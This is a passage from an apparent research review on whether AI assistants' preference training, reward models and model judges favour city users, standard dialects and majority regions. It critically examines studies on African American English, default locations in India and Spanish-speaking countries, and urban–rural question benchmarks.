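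Telling a judge to answer as a member of a particular group is an unreliable fix. Occhipinti and colleagues found that it moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. The study covered race, education, age and gender, not region or dialect, but a judge told to answer as an Egyptian villager might similarly produce a stereotype. The bias toward graduates' ratings is probably the most relevant finding. Human pools also contain many graduates, so replacing human annotators with a model judge may change less than one would expect.

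*The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, compared world regions. With profiles built from three of its datasets, the models' labels were furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. With profiles from a fourth dataset, the pattern varied by model, so it may not hold for other kinds of text.

Model judges can also agree more often with one kind of paid annotator than another. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had compared each pair of answers. Where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the two pools picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Some of this disagreement is noise that would also appear between two pairs of crowd workers. The three model judges Jha tested agreed with the crowd workers about 4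 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts.

The choice of pool did not change the overall ranking of the six AI models that had written the answers. Jha finds this only weakly reassuring, because changing the pool would probably reorder a ranking of ten or more models. A reward model learns from individual comparisons rather than a ranking, so Jha suspects that the differences between pools carry over into training, but did not test this.

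Using a single judge also removes the disagreement that a human pool would record. In the refrigerator example, the villagers' choices kept the app answer's share of wins down to 76%. A judge that consistently favoured the app would raise that share to nearly 100%, and the assistant would then hardly ever give the neighbour answer, even at β = 1. Real judges are less consistent; those in Jha's study reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Such reversals would pull the recorded split back towards even, but they would reflect the order of the answers rather than the villagers' preferences.

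Written rules shape what both judges and people choose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) contains Anthropic's current rules for its assistant and describes itself as crucial to the training process. Anthropic uses it to create artificial training data and to rank answers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Ranking answers is the job annotators did for InstructGPT. The document lists "several Claude models" among its contributors, so some of the rules' wording may come from earlier versions of the assistant they govern.

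Fortune (2026) reports that the constitution replaced a simpler list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist answer, with explanations of why the assistant should behave in certain ways. This leaves more to the judge's interpretation. A rule against racist answers settles many comparisons, but under a general aim of being helpful, the judge still has to decide which answer to the refrigerator question would help somebody whose home it has no information about.

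Developers have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model, and in 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave. A sample of 1,000 Americans that matched the census would include about 200 rural people, enough to detect a large disagreement, but a global sample of that size would include very few villagers who speak any one language. City people and villagers might also vote for the same principle, such as giving practical advice, and disagree only when they saw the model's answers.

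Annotators therefore probably decide less than they did in 2022, though developers seldom publish what share of their preference data still comes from people. Where rules and judges have taken over, a well-chosen rule could change the model's answers much more than recruiting more villagers would. Someone at the developer would first have to notice that the app answer assumes a city. They could then write a rule that advice should not depend on city services unless the user is known to live in a city, and a judge or an annotator anywhere could use it to mark down the answer that mentions only the app.

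## Do reward models favour the standard variety over dialects?

Suppose an assistant writes the neighbour answer twice, once in standard English and once in African American English. The advice is identical, so a reward model whose scores were based only on the advice would give both versions the same score. If it scores the dialect version lower, training will make the assistant less likely to write in the dialect, even if every annotator liked the advice.

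Even if a reward model doesn't score dialect lower than the standard variety, it might be worse at ranking good advice above bad when the text is in dialect. Researchers have looked for both faults, mostly using African American English.

### Seventeen reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 publicly available reward models. They started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a common test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. Nearly all of the text was in standard English, so they converted it into African American Language with two sets of rules. Ten rules change the grammar, for example by dropping the "is" from "What is identity theft?", and ten more change spellings to reflect pronunciation.

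On the original text, the models gave the better answer the higher score 78% of the time on average, and on the converted text 4 percentage points less often. All 17 models did worse, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English, the reward model scored a refusal above an answer of just "1234", but after conversion it scored "1234" higher.

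That example also shows a weakness of the test. Conversion had filled the refusal with phrases like "deh owner of deh device", while "1234" contained nothing to convert. In four of the eight mistakes that Mire and colleagues print, the wrong answer is a few words long and almost unchanged, while the right answer is longer and full of odd spellings such as "infermation". A reward model that gives lower scores to strange spelling would make the same mistakes even without any bias against African American English. Linguistics students who speak the dialect checked the spelling rules on social media posts and rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

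The next test compared the two versions of each answer directly. The result depended almost entirely on who had produced the dialect text.

| Source of the dialect text | Models scoring the standard version higher | Models scoring the dialect version higher | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rules | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 6 | 9 | 2 |

With the converted answers, the standard version scored higher by a large margin, 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The human-written set paired 2,365 texts, mostly tweets, with standard versions also written by people. The 17 gaps in this set averaged about 0.07 standard deviations in favour of African American English.

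Both sets are poor stand-ins for a reward model's training data. The tweets weren't replies to anything, so Mire and colleagues left the prompt blank and had the models score each tweet as if an assistant had written it. The converted answers do read like an assistant's, but they may not closely resemble the dialect. A classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles African American English gave the human-written dialect texts an average of 0.39. The converted answers averaged only 0.10, below even the standard versions of the tweets, at 0.19. The classifier was trained on tweets, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, all the evidence for a consistent penalty comes from the converted answers, whose dialect is less realistic.

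The same caution applies to a test of how the models score replies to a dialect speaker. When the prompt was in converted African American English, all 17 models scored a standard reply above a dialect one, by an average of 0.57 standard deviations. The average was 0.62 when the prompt was in standard English, so the user's dialect made almost no difference to which reply scored higher.

Ordinary language models show a similar tendency, so it may not start with reward models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that all of them predicted a standard continuation more easily than a dialect one, even after a passage in the dialect. The models differed more when they had to choose between two continuations. After a dialect passage, Phi-4 picked the standard continuation 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 picked the dialect one 63.4% of the time.

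### How much dialect is in the preference data?

Mire and colleagues found public training data for 13 of the 17 reward models. They ran the dialect classifier on samples of it and got average scores between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as for RewardBench's standard English answers. These averages suggest that the data contain very little dialect, though they don't measure the share of texts written in it. The researchers think this could explain part of the drop in accuracy, but they didn't test that by training a reward model on more dialect.

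A later audit, *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026), used software to look for specific dialect features, such as *ain't*. It found features of African American English or Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) in 0.81% of the prompts in one open preference dataset and 0.64% in another. The true shares are probably lower, because when a panel of experts checked a sample of what the software had flagged in ChatGPT conversations, they confirmed only 3 of 13 cases of African American English and none of the 5 cases of Singlish.

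An annotator pool could include many dialect speakers and still teach the reward model almost nothing about dialect, because the prompts and answers they judge are in standard English.

### Differences before any reward model

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang compared paired dialect and standard texts at each stage of model development and found differences well before preference training. This suggests that reward models are not the main cause of the disparity.

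The first appears when a model splits text into tokens. A tokenizer may have a single token for "building" but need three for "buildin'". Across seven tokenizers, tweets in African American English took an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions. Yang also used rules to convert standard text into five varieties. Appalachian English needed the most tokens, followed by African American English, Chicano English and then the standard text. Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer than the standard, perhaps because the conversion drops small words.

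Yang tested whether tokenization causes the gap in accuracy between standard and dialect reasoning problems by having nine models read the problems one character at a time, so that "building" and "buildin'" were both split into single characters. If token splitting were the cause, the gap should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. This is fairly good evidence that the way a tokenizer splits the prompt is not the main cause. But the models had been trained on ordinary tokens, so the test can't rule out harm from tokenization during training.

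Dialect was also harder for the models to predict. Their average loss per token was about 0.56 higher on the problems in African American English, so their perplexity was about 1.75 times as high (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75).

Yang then looked at what a model would learn from each text. Training on a text shifts a model's parameters in some direction, called the gradient. If a model would learn the same thing from two texts, their gradients should have a similarity close to 1. In nine models that had only been pretrained, the average similarity between two unrelated problems in standard English was 0.57. Between the standard and dialect versions of the same problem it was 0.35, about the same as between the standard version and a copy with 15% of its letters randomly deleted (0.36).

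Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text, but the measurement shows only that the form of a text has a large influence on the gradient. A gradient reflects every token, so it includes what a model would learn about grammar and spelling as well as about the problem. Two standard texts teach mostly the same grammar, even if one is about trains and the other about apples. The result therefore does not show that the model fails to learn the content of dialect text. Training models would have tested this directly, but Yang did not train any.

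Dialect is also easy to detect inside a model. A simple classifier could identify the problem's dialect more than 99% of the time, using the numbers a model computes just before it answers. It was still right at least 86% of the time when the models read one character at a time. An assistant needs this information to reply in a user's dialect, so its presence is not a bias in itself.

The effect on answers would matter most to users. Yang tested eight models on 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In both conditions, every model scored lower on problems in African American English than on those in standard English, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in standard English and 88.0% in African American English.

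Unfamiliar spelling or wording can't be the whole explanation. In a related test, switching to the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while adding random typing errors or translating the problems into another language lowered it by at most 1.2. The models may handle dialect grammar badly. Some of the rewritten problems may also no longer mean quite the same thing, and one ambiguous word can change the answer to a logic puzzle. Yang checked that paired texts had similar meanings for the tweets and the rule-converted texts, but not for these problems.

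### Ten reward models that don't agree

Yang found no consistent penalty for dialect in ten newer reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the standard version of a problem and once after the version in African American English. Five models scored the answer higher after the standard version, three scored it higher after the dialect version, and two showed no clear difference.

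The variety that scored higher also changed with the topic. Across the ten models combined, programming problems scored slightly higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in the dialect. Mathematics showed no clear difference. Of two Allen Institute reward models built on different versions of the same Llama model, the one built on the version with only pretraining favoured standard English, and the one built on the assistant version favoured the dialect.

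There was no sign of a penalty for individual dialect words either. Yang had the models score single words as replies to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than words found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". But "Calculate" is a poor answer in any dialect, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models favour dialect.

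These findings don't contradict those of Mire and colleagues, because the two studies changed different parts of the conversation. Mire and colleagues compared a standard answer with a dialect answer to the same prompt. Yang kept the answer the same and changed the dialect of the prompt.

The difference matters because training depends on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives the app answer 3 and the neighbour answer 2 when someone asks about the refrigerator in standard English, but 2 and 1 when they ask in dialect. Both scores are one point lower in dialect, but the gap is still one point, so the assistant learns the same preference. The flips that Yang found could be harmless shifts of this kind, so they are weak evidence about what an assistant learns, though they are good evidence against a fixed penalty for dialect.

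Both results could well be true, since models can perform persistently worse on dialects without reward models consistently penalising them. Misunderstanding a dialect may harm its speakers as much as prejudice against it, but the remedy is practice with the dialect rather than correcting prejudice. The performance gap on reasoning problems is now better established than the reward-model penalty.

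### Before and after preference training

Another approach is to compare the same model before and after each stage of training. The first prominent study to do this for dialects was *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024; this is Diyi Yang, not the author of *The Dialect Tax*). It gave the model transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other has to guess it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to guess the word too.

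Before fine-tuning, the models guessed correctly only about 5% to 8% of the time, and the three Englishes differed by about one percentage point. Afterwards, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. Most of the gap came from fine-tuning on example answers, which in one model raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian English and 20.3 for Indian English. Preference training had a much smaller effect.

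The small gap before fine-tuning may be misleading, because a model that gets nineteen out of twenty guesses wrong has little room to do worse on Indian English than on American English. Pretraining could have given it a better grasp of American English that showed only once fine-tuning had taught it to play the game. The comparison is also between countries, so it doesn't show whether results would differ between Lagos and a Nigerian village.

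Ryan and colleagues also found a case in which a reward model's bias did not carry over to the assistant. The reward model used to train an assistant called Starling ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, but Starling's rankings stayed close to those of the model it had started from. The researchers suggest that questions about countries had rarely come up in preference training, so the reward model had little effect on Starling's rankings. If the same applies to dialect, a biased reward model may do less damage than we would expect from its scores.

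*DiaLLM* (2026), a study of adapting models to English dialects, also found that preference training after fine-tuning mostly produced small, inconsistent changes. In the most detailed later test, Kou and colleagues followed ten families of open models through each stage of training. They wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English and used a ratio to measure how far the replies moved towards the user's variety. A ratio of 1 means that replies to the dialect and standard versions of a request differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that the replies don't differ.

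For British spelling, the ratio in one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.171 after pretraining to 0.120 after fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference training. For African American English, the ratio started lower. On real tweets in the dialect, it ranged from 0.003 to 0.150 after pretraining, depending on how the researchers presented the text. After fine-tuning it was 0.008, so the model had almost stopped matching the dialect before preference training began.

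The model could still write African American English when told to, using the dialect's features at about 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with less than 1% by default.

Kou and colleagues then asked whether preference training treats varieties differently even when the replies all come out in standard English. They took two replies to each request with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in the standard. They measured u, the average change per token that a training stage made to the log-probability of a reply, and calculated a "matching bonus":

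[u(dialect reply) − u(standard reply)] after a dialect request, minus

[u(dialect reply) − u(standard reply)] after a standard request.

The subtraction removes any general change in how likely the model is to write dialect. A positive bonus means training made the model more likely to match this kind of user in particular.

Preference training penalised African American English in nine of the ten model families. After adjustment for the length of the replies and how likely they were before training, it favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten. The difference was small, about 2% in probability per token.

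The result for all ten families is also less secure than it appears. Kou and colleagues chose this test after registering their plans, and the analysis they had planned pointed the same way in nine families, but clearly in only two. The comparison also sets spellings such as *colour* against grammar such as *who keep dragging me*, so the result may reflect the kind of feature rather than the status of the variety.

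Kou and colleagues tested whether preference data can change how an assistant writes by repeating a small model's preference training with extra pairs in which a dialect reply beat the same reply in standard English. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs made no detectable difference to features the pairs hadn't taught. With 60,000, a third of all the training pairs, the model began to match its users' dialect, but it also used dialect in replies to people who had written in standard English. If larger models behave similarly, recruiting a few more dialect speakers as annotators is unlikely to change the variety an assistant writes in.

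A model's deeper associations with a dialect seem just as hard to shift. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 using three kinds of preference training and measured which personality traits and jobs it linked to writers of African American English. The overall pattern barely changed, even when they used preference data that GPT-3.5 had translated into the dialect.

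Finished assistants also don't treat all dialects alike. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues tested five deployed chatbots and found ratios of at most 0.009 for African American English, but between 0.116 and 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. Both have low prestige, so prestige alone doesn't explain the difference. The chatbots may treat Pidgin more like a separate language, which many linguists consider it to be.

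### Is this a bias towards cities?

Most Black Americans live in or around cities, so most speakers of African American English probably do too. A reward model that scored African American English below standard English would put many people in Chicago and Atlanta at a disadvantage, while favouring a variety that a schoolteacher in rural Kansas also writes. This bias towards the standard variety could therefore hurt city people more than country people.

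Detecting a bias towards cities requires comparing an urban dialect with a rural one. The closest these studies come to a rural dialect is Appalachian English, from a mountainous region that is more rural than the United States as a whole. In Yang's tests, it needed more tokens than African American English, as one would expect from a bias against rural speech. But the models predicted it more easily, with a perplexity typically 2.1 times that of the standard version, compared with 3.1 times for African American English. The conversion rules change some dialects more than others, so neither the token counts nor the perplexities compare the two dialects fairly.

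The results can't be traced to where annotators live, either, because none of these studies trained reward models on judgements from people in different places. Three of the four assistants that Ryan and colleagues studied learned their preferences from GPT-4's judgements rather than from human annotators.

Comparing a pool of annotators from Cairo with one from Upper Egyptian villages could separate a bias towards the standard from a bias towards the capital, because Cairo's everyday speech is itself a dialect. Both pools would judge the same answers in Standard Arabic, Cairo Arabic and Upper Egyptian Arabic, and each pool's choices would be used to train a separate reward model. If both models scored Standard Arabic highest and the two dialects about equally, they would have a bias towards the standard but not the capital. If only the model trained on the Cairo pool's choices scored Cairo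 Arabic well above Upper Egyptian Arabic, the annotators would be the likely cause.

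## Whom does a model assume it is talking to?

Suppose someone asks an assistant in English for the emergency phone number without saying where they are. The right answer is 911 in the United States, 999 in Britain and 000 in Australia. An assistant that replies only "911" has assumed the user is in the United States. Researchers can use questions like this to measure which location a model assumes by default.

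The test has four steps:

1. Researchers choose questions whose right answer varies by place, and collect the right answer for each place.
2. They put the questions to a model without naming a place.
3. They match each reply to every place where it would be right.
4. They compare how often each place's answer comes up with how often they would expect it to.

The result depends heavily on the share of city replies one expects in the fourth step. Suppose that 60 out of 100 replies to the refrigerator question assume a city. That is a slight lean towards the city compared with an even split, and a bigger one compared with Egypt's population, which is about 43% urban. But if 75% of the people who use the assistant in Egypt lived in cities, 60 replies would be less than their share. A developer who wanted to suit as many current users as possible might choose this last comparison, but it leaves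 out any villagers who stopped using the assistant because its advice didn't suit them.

### Five regions of India

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) built INDICA, a test of this kind for India. Through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, they recruited five people from each of five regions (North, South, East, West and Central) who had spent more than half their lives there. All 25 answered the same 611 questions about everyday customs, such as how to greet a friend's parents or where people keep their valuables. The researchers counted a region as having an agreed answer if at least four of its five participants gave the same one. They kept the 515 questions that had an agreed answer in at least one region.

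Each of the five regions had an agreed answer to 132 questions, and that answer was the same in all five regions for 52 of them (39.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mostly regional. For example, the southern answer for games at the harvest festival was *jallikattu*, a bull-taming contest, while the central answer was kite flying.

But the researchers' strict way of comparing answers also makes the regions look more different than they are. For example, they counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. A panel's agreed answer included cotton only if at least four of its five members named it. If everyone in India named silk and 60% also named cotton, that would happen about 34% of the time, and five panels would all give the same answer only about 13% of the time.

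A looser rule gives a very different figure. GPT-4o made a first pass through the answers and accepted any element that all five regions shared. It found agreement on 75 of 106 questions (71%), and the researchers' own review cut this to 49. (An appendix gives these numbers, and its total of 106 doesn't match the 132 in the main text.)

To find the models' default region, Madhusudan and colleagues turned 79 questions with at least three different regional answers into multiple-choice questions. One asks for the most common gift to new parents. The prompt mentions Indian cultural practices but no region, and each model answered each question 30 times, with the options in a random order. This is how the scoring would work for an invented model:

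| Option | Region that gave this answer | Times chosen out of 30 | Credit for each region | Credit expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewelry | North | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Clothes | East and West | 9 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 1.2 |
| Bangles | South | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Sweets | Central | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

This model's default user would be a northerner. The scoring is a little rough, because a model that picks jewelry gets credit only for the North even though the Central panel's full answer was "jewelry and sweets".

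The eight real models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3. Across all 79 questions, they produced these ratios:

| Region | Average ratio | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 1.37 | 1.25 to 1.46 |
| North | 1.21 | 1.14 to 1.32 |
| South | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| East | 0.82 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| West | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.86 |

Every model chose answers from Central and North India more often than expected by chance. The paper's abstract reports an excess of 30 to 40% for both regions, but the detailed results show an average of 37% for Central India and only 21% for North India.

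The evidence is also weaker than the paper's p-values (below 0.001) suggest, because they were calculated as if all 30 runs of a question were independent. If a model usually picks the same option, 30 runs provide little more information than one. The average model chose the Central answer on the equivalent of about 21 of the 79 questions, compared with about 16 expected by chance. A different set of 79 questions could plausibly produce a smaller gap. The agreement between the eight models only partly strengthens the evidence, since they all answered the same questions.

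Central India may also come out ahead because its customs are the most typical. Its answers matched the North's on 68.3% of all questions and the West's on 65.0%, the two highest rates for any pair of regions. A model that guessed what most Indians do could therefore pick Central answers. But this doesn't explain why the West came last, because its answers matched the North's almost as often (63.7%).

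The chance baseline also ignores population. Uttar Pradesh has more than 200 million people, so a model that weighted answers by population would favour whichever region contained it. India's official zonal councils put the state in the Central zone. *Mapping the burden prevalence of neural tube defects across Indian regions* (Sinha, Mudgal and colleagues, 2025), one of two medical studies that INDICA cites for its regions, puts it in the North. The models favoured both the Central and North regions.

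### Is the default a big city?

The West, the region that the models chose least, probably includes Mumbai, India's financial capital. Madhusudan and colleagues list the states only for the South, but the West's answers include the festival Ganesh Chaturthi and the forms of address *kaka* and *kaku*, which point to Mumbai's state, Maharashtra. The West is also more urban than central India, the region that came first. In India's 2011 census, about 45% of people in Maharashtra lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in Madhya Pradesh, which nearly any definition of central India would include.

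The models' default Indian doesn't seem to be from the biggest or richest city. Delhi could account for some of North India's lead, but it can't easily explain why Central India did even better.

Language fits the pattern better. Hindi is the main language of much of northern and central India, and Madhusudan and colleagues point out that it has far more web text than languages such as Odia or Kannada. They also suggest that Bollywood has spread northern and central customs, and describe the industry as centred in those regions, although its studios are in Mumbai. Hindi films could still spread these customs if they mostly show northern weddings and festivals, but then the default would depend on the films' content rather than where they are made.

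INDICA can't show whether the models favour city people within a region. Its participants had to be online and write in English, and the researchers acknowledge that rural customs may differ. The "Central" answer may represent only a few graduates in Bhopal. The test also covers one country rather than one language. A Tamil speaker in Chennai and a Hindi speaker in Bhopal differ in language as well as region, and the models answered questions about both sets of customs in English. A closer test for Hindi would ask questions in Hindi and compare answers from people in Delhi with answers from people in a village in Bihar.

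### What changes when the question names the region

Madhusudan and colleagues also asked the models 1,630 questions that did name the region, such as "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Depending on the model, only 13.4% to 20.9% of the answers were fully correct.

This result sounds worse than it is, because an answer lost half its credit if it added anything to the panel's answer, even something true. Another 61% to 75% of answers were partly correct, and 11% to 18% were wrong. The researchers looked at 100 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's partly correct answers and found that 89 had simply included too much. For instance, the panel from the West said that people avoid black on auspicious holidays. The model mentioned black too, but added rules about mourning, the new moon and particular days of the week.

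The scores hardly differed by region, with a gap of only three to five percentage points for fully correct answers. The models scored about as well on the West as on Central India, yet gave western answers much less often when the question didn't name a region. The default therefore seems to reflect a model's assumptions more than its knowledge. If the same were true of villages, which INDICA didn't test, a villager could get much better advice by mentioning the village.

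### Countries that share a language

A multiple-choice question forces a model to pick one place, but a real assistant can give several answers or ask where the user lives. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) let the models answer freely. They wrote 44 questions on topics such as the emergency number, the legal drinking age and the end of the tax year. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and supplied the answers for each country where the language has at least a million native speakers, 2,156 in all. The team then put the questions to 32 models with no other instructions.

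To find which countries the replies favoured, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated

regional bias = a country's share of the matches in the model's replies ÷ its share of the matches in the answer key.

A score of 1 is neutral, and a higher score means the model gives the country's answer more often than expected from the answer key. A reply that matches several countries counts for each of them. For example, "911" in reply to a question in Spanish is right for both Mexico and the United States.

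In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

Countries with more speakers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.64 between a country's average score and the logarithm of its number of speakers. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines", but the effect is much smaller than that phrase suggests. A country with ten times as many speakers scores only 0.19 higher on average. If the smaller country scored 0.90, we would expect the larger one to score about 1.09, meaning the models would give its answer about a fifth more often relative to the answer key. A model that answered in proportion to speakers would give it ten times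 as often.

Whether this is unfair again depends on the baseline. The answer key has the same number of questions for every country, even though Mexico has about 20 times as many people as El Salvador. The models underrepresent Salvadorans relative to the answer key, but may well overrepresent them relative to their share of Spanish speakers. Someone in El Salvador who gets Mexico's answer is still poorly served, but a perfectly representative set of annotators or texts wouldn't necessarily help small countries.

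Speaker numbers also leave 59% of the variation between countries unexplained. Spain and Mexico are both among the favoured countries, though Spain has fewer than half as many people. Wealth, the amount of text online and the prestige of European Spanish could all contribute, but the study doesn't separate them.

The models also gave American answers to questions asked in languages other than English. The American answer appeared in 50% of these replies on average, compared with the 26% expected from coincidence. Most of these additions were unnecessary rather than wrong. One model, asked in Korean for the international phone code, gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In about 6.5% of replies, the American answer replaced the local one. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the United States Constitution.

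Mor-Lan and colleagues compared several openly available models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Tuning generally made the models treat countries that share a language more equally, but it also increased their American bias. The researchers suggest both changes happened because the tuned models listed more answers per question. A longer list can include smaller countries, but the extra answer was very often the American one. Longer lists correlated very strongly with American bias (0.95) and less strongly with equality between countries (0.47), and the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

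This is some of the best evidence that training after pretraining changes a model's default user. It doesn't show that annotators caused the change, because the comparison covers everything the developers did after pretraining, including fine-tuning on example answers. The study also compares only countries. Someone in Mexico City and someone in a village in Chiapas both dial 911, so the emergency number a model gives can't show which of them it treats as the default user.

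### Urban and rural America

The most direct comparison of urban and rural places comes from the United States. For *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) drew more than 12,000 questions about local places from census data, local news and social media, and tested models on them. The models did better on urban areas when the questions came from local news, and better on rural areas when they came from social media.

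Gao and Thebault-Spieker attribute the urban advantage to a lack of data about rural places, and the urban penalty to the slang and convoluted conversations of dense cities. A Chicago forum may well use a nickname for a junction that only residents would recognise, while people in a small county may just write the name of the road. The questions could also differ in difficulty. A busy city forum can have long discussions of one bakery's opening hours, and a question about those would be hard even for most people in Chicago.

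A related benchmark, *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), contains 14,782 questions about 526 counties. OpenAI's o3 model wrote some of them from local news stories and Reddit threads, and others came from official statistics. One sample question asks which fungus linked to bird droppings had raised health concerns in Honolulu. The best of 13 models got 56.8% of the news and Reddit questions right, and none got more than 15.5% of the numerical ones. A numerical answer had to be within 2% of the true figure, and some of these questions would be hard even for residents, few of whom could say what percentage of their county's cropland farmers had fertilized in 2022.

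Gao and colleagues published these scores by model and type of question, not by urban and rural county. They also label some counties "suburban" that the government classifies as outside metropolitan areas, and they put most true suburbs in their urban group. The rural counties with questions from news or Reddit are those with a local paper or an active online forum, so the places people write about least are missing.

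The questions in both studies are about particular areas, so they test how well a model answers questions about a place. They don't test which place its answers default to when nobody names one. INDICA's results suggest that a model can answer accurately about one place and still default to another. For example, a model could answer questions about a rural county well and still give a user who asks about a broken refrigerator advice meant for someone in Chicago.

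A simple urban bias would give cities an advantage in both formal news and social media, so the social media result counts against it. That result also fits Dunn and colleagues' finding that models were not clearly better at predicting tweets from places with more air traffic. But formal news is closer to what a user might need for a question about a council decision or a hospital closure. Rural people could be at a disadvantage there even if models handle their casual writing well.

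### When the user gives a clue

People often reveal something about themselves in a prompt, and models change their advice in response. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, tested this with restaurants in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They invented 320 users who differed in age, sex, income and whether they were locals or visitors, and sent nearly a million requests to five models.

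In one version of the experiment, the models picked ten restaurants for each user from a list of 100 real ones. Every user in a neighbourhood had the same list, so any difference had to come from how the models treated the users. The typical bill at the restaurants they picked was more than twice as high for users with household incomes above $200,000 as for those with incomes below $25,000. The models also picked more expensive restaurants for tourists than for locals.

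Some of this is sensible, since a poor user may not want to see restaurants they can't afford. To separate good personalisation from stereotype, Chen and colleagues included the same generous budget in every user's prompt. The richest users were still shown restaurants where the bill was $13.30 higher than at those shown to the poorest. Eight of the 13 statistically significant differences between groups remained significant.

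The models also gave better recommendations in some neighbourhoods than in others. Without the list, 31% of the restaurants they named didn't match any real one nearby. This happened more often in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors, fewer online reviews and lower population density, but also in richer ones. Letting one model search the web clearly helped in only two of the five cities. The study included no rural places, but if the pattern for density continued outside the cities, villages would get the worst recommendations.

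Dialect is a less explicit clue than a stated income. An assistant probably could use it, since Yang could identify a prompt's dialect from models' internal representations, and Barnhart and colleagues found that Llama 3 linked African American English with particular jobs and traits. But neither result shows that dialect speakers get different advice. A model can detect a dialect and stereotype its speakers, yet still give everyone the same advice, such as to book a repair through the app.

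One could test this by asking the refrigerator question in Cairo Arabic and in Upper Egyptian Arabic. If only the Upper Egyptian version produced the neighbour answer, the dialect would have changed the substance of the advice. Many villagers would find the neighbour answer helpful, but someone from Upper Egypt who now rents a flat in Cairo would get advice suited to a place they left 20 years ago.

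A difference could also mean that the model had misunderstood one version. The budget experiment suggests that researchers could learn more by adding "I live in a flat in Cairo" to both versions. If the advice became the same, the model had probably been guessing the user's location from the dialect. If it still differed, the cause would have to be something else, such as a misunderstanding or a stereotype about people who speak that way.

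### Transport, health care and farming

The studies above barely cover the kinds of advice where an urban assumption would matter most. Only two of INDICA's 79 multiple-choice questions concern traffic and transport. LocalBench includes the share of workers who commute by public transport and the share of cropland that is fertilized, but a person in a rural county is more likely to ask how to get to work without a car, or when to fertilize.

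Suppose someone asks how to get to a hospital appointment at eight in the morning. "Check the bus times and allow an extra half hour" assumes a place with an early bus. In a village, it may be more useful to arrange a lift the day before or ask the hospital for a later appointment. For someone with a high fever, "go to a walk-in clinic tonight" assumes one is within reach. The medical judgement may be right everywhere, but the advice leaves out what to do if the nearest clinic is three hours away.

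In farming, a model could misjudge the scale of the work. If someone says only that their tomatoes have blight, the model may answer as if to a gardener and suggest picking off the affected leaves and moving the pots under cover. A farmer with two hectares of tomatoes can't do that, and needs to know what to spray, when, and how long to wait before harvest. But advice for two hectares would serve a city gardener about as badly, and gardeners may far outnumber tomato farmers among the people who ask.

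Advice is harder to score than an emergency number because a reply can suit one place without being wrong in another. Researchers could count what a reply takes for granted, such as same-day delivery, a nearby pharmacy or a bus, as a practical way to score it. They could ask each question three times, once with no location, once from a named city and once from a named village. If the reply without a location took nearly the same things for granted as the city reply, and the village reply differed, the model would be assuming by default that its user lives in a city.

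## What does the mismatch cost people, and what do they want instead?

A villager who gets advice meant for someone in a Cairo flat can usually ask again. It is harder to recover from a decision that someone else makes with a model's help, such as rejecting a job application or deleting a post, because the person affected may never learn that their dialect influenced it.

### Judgements about the writer

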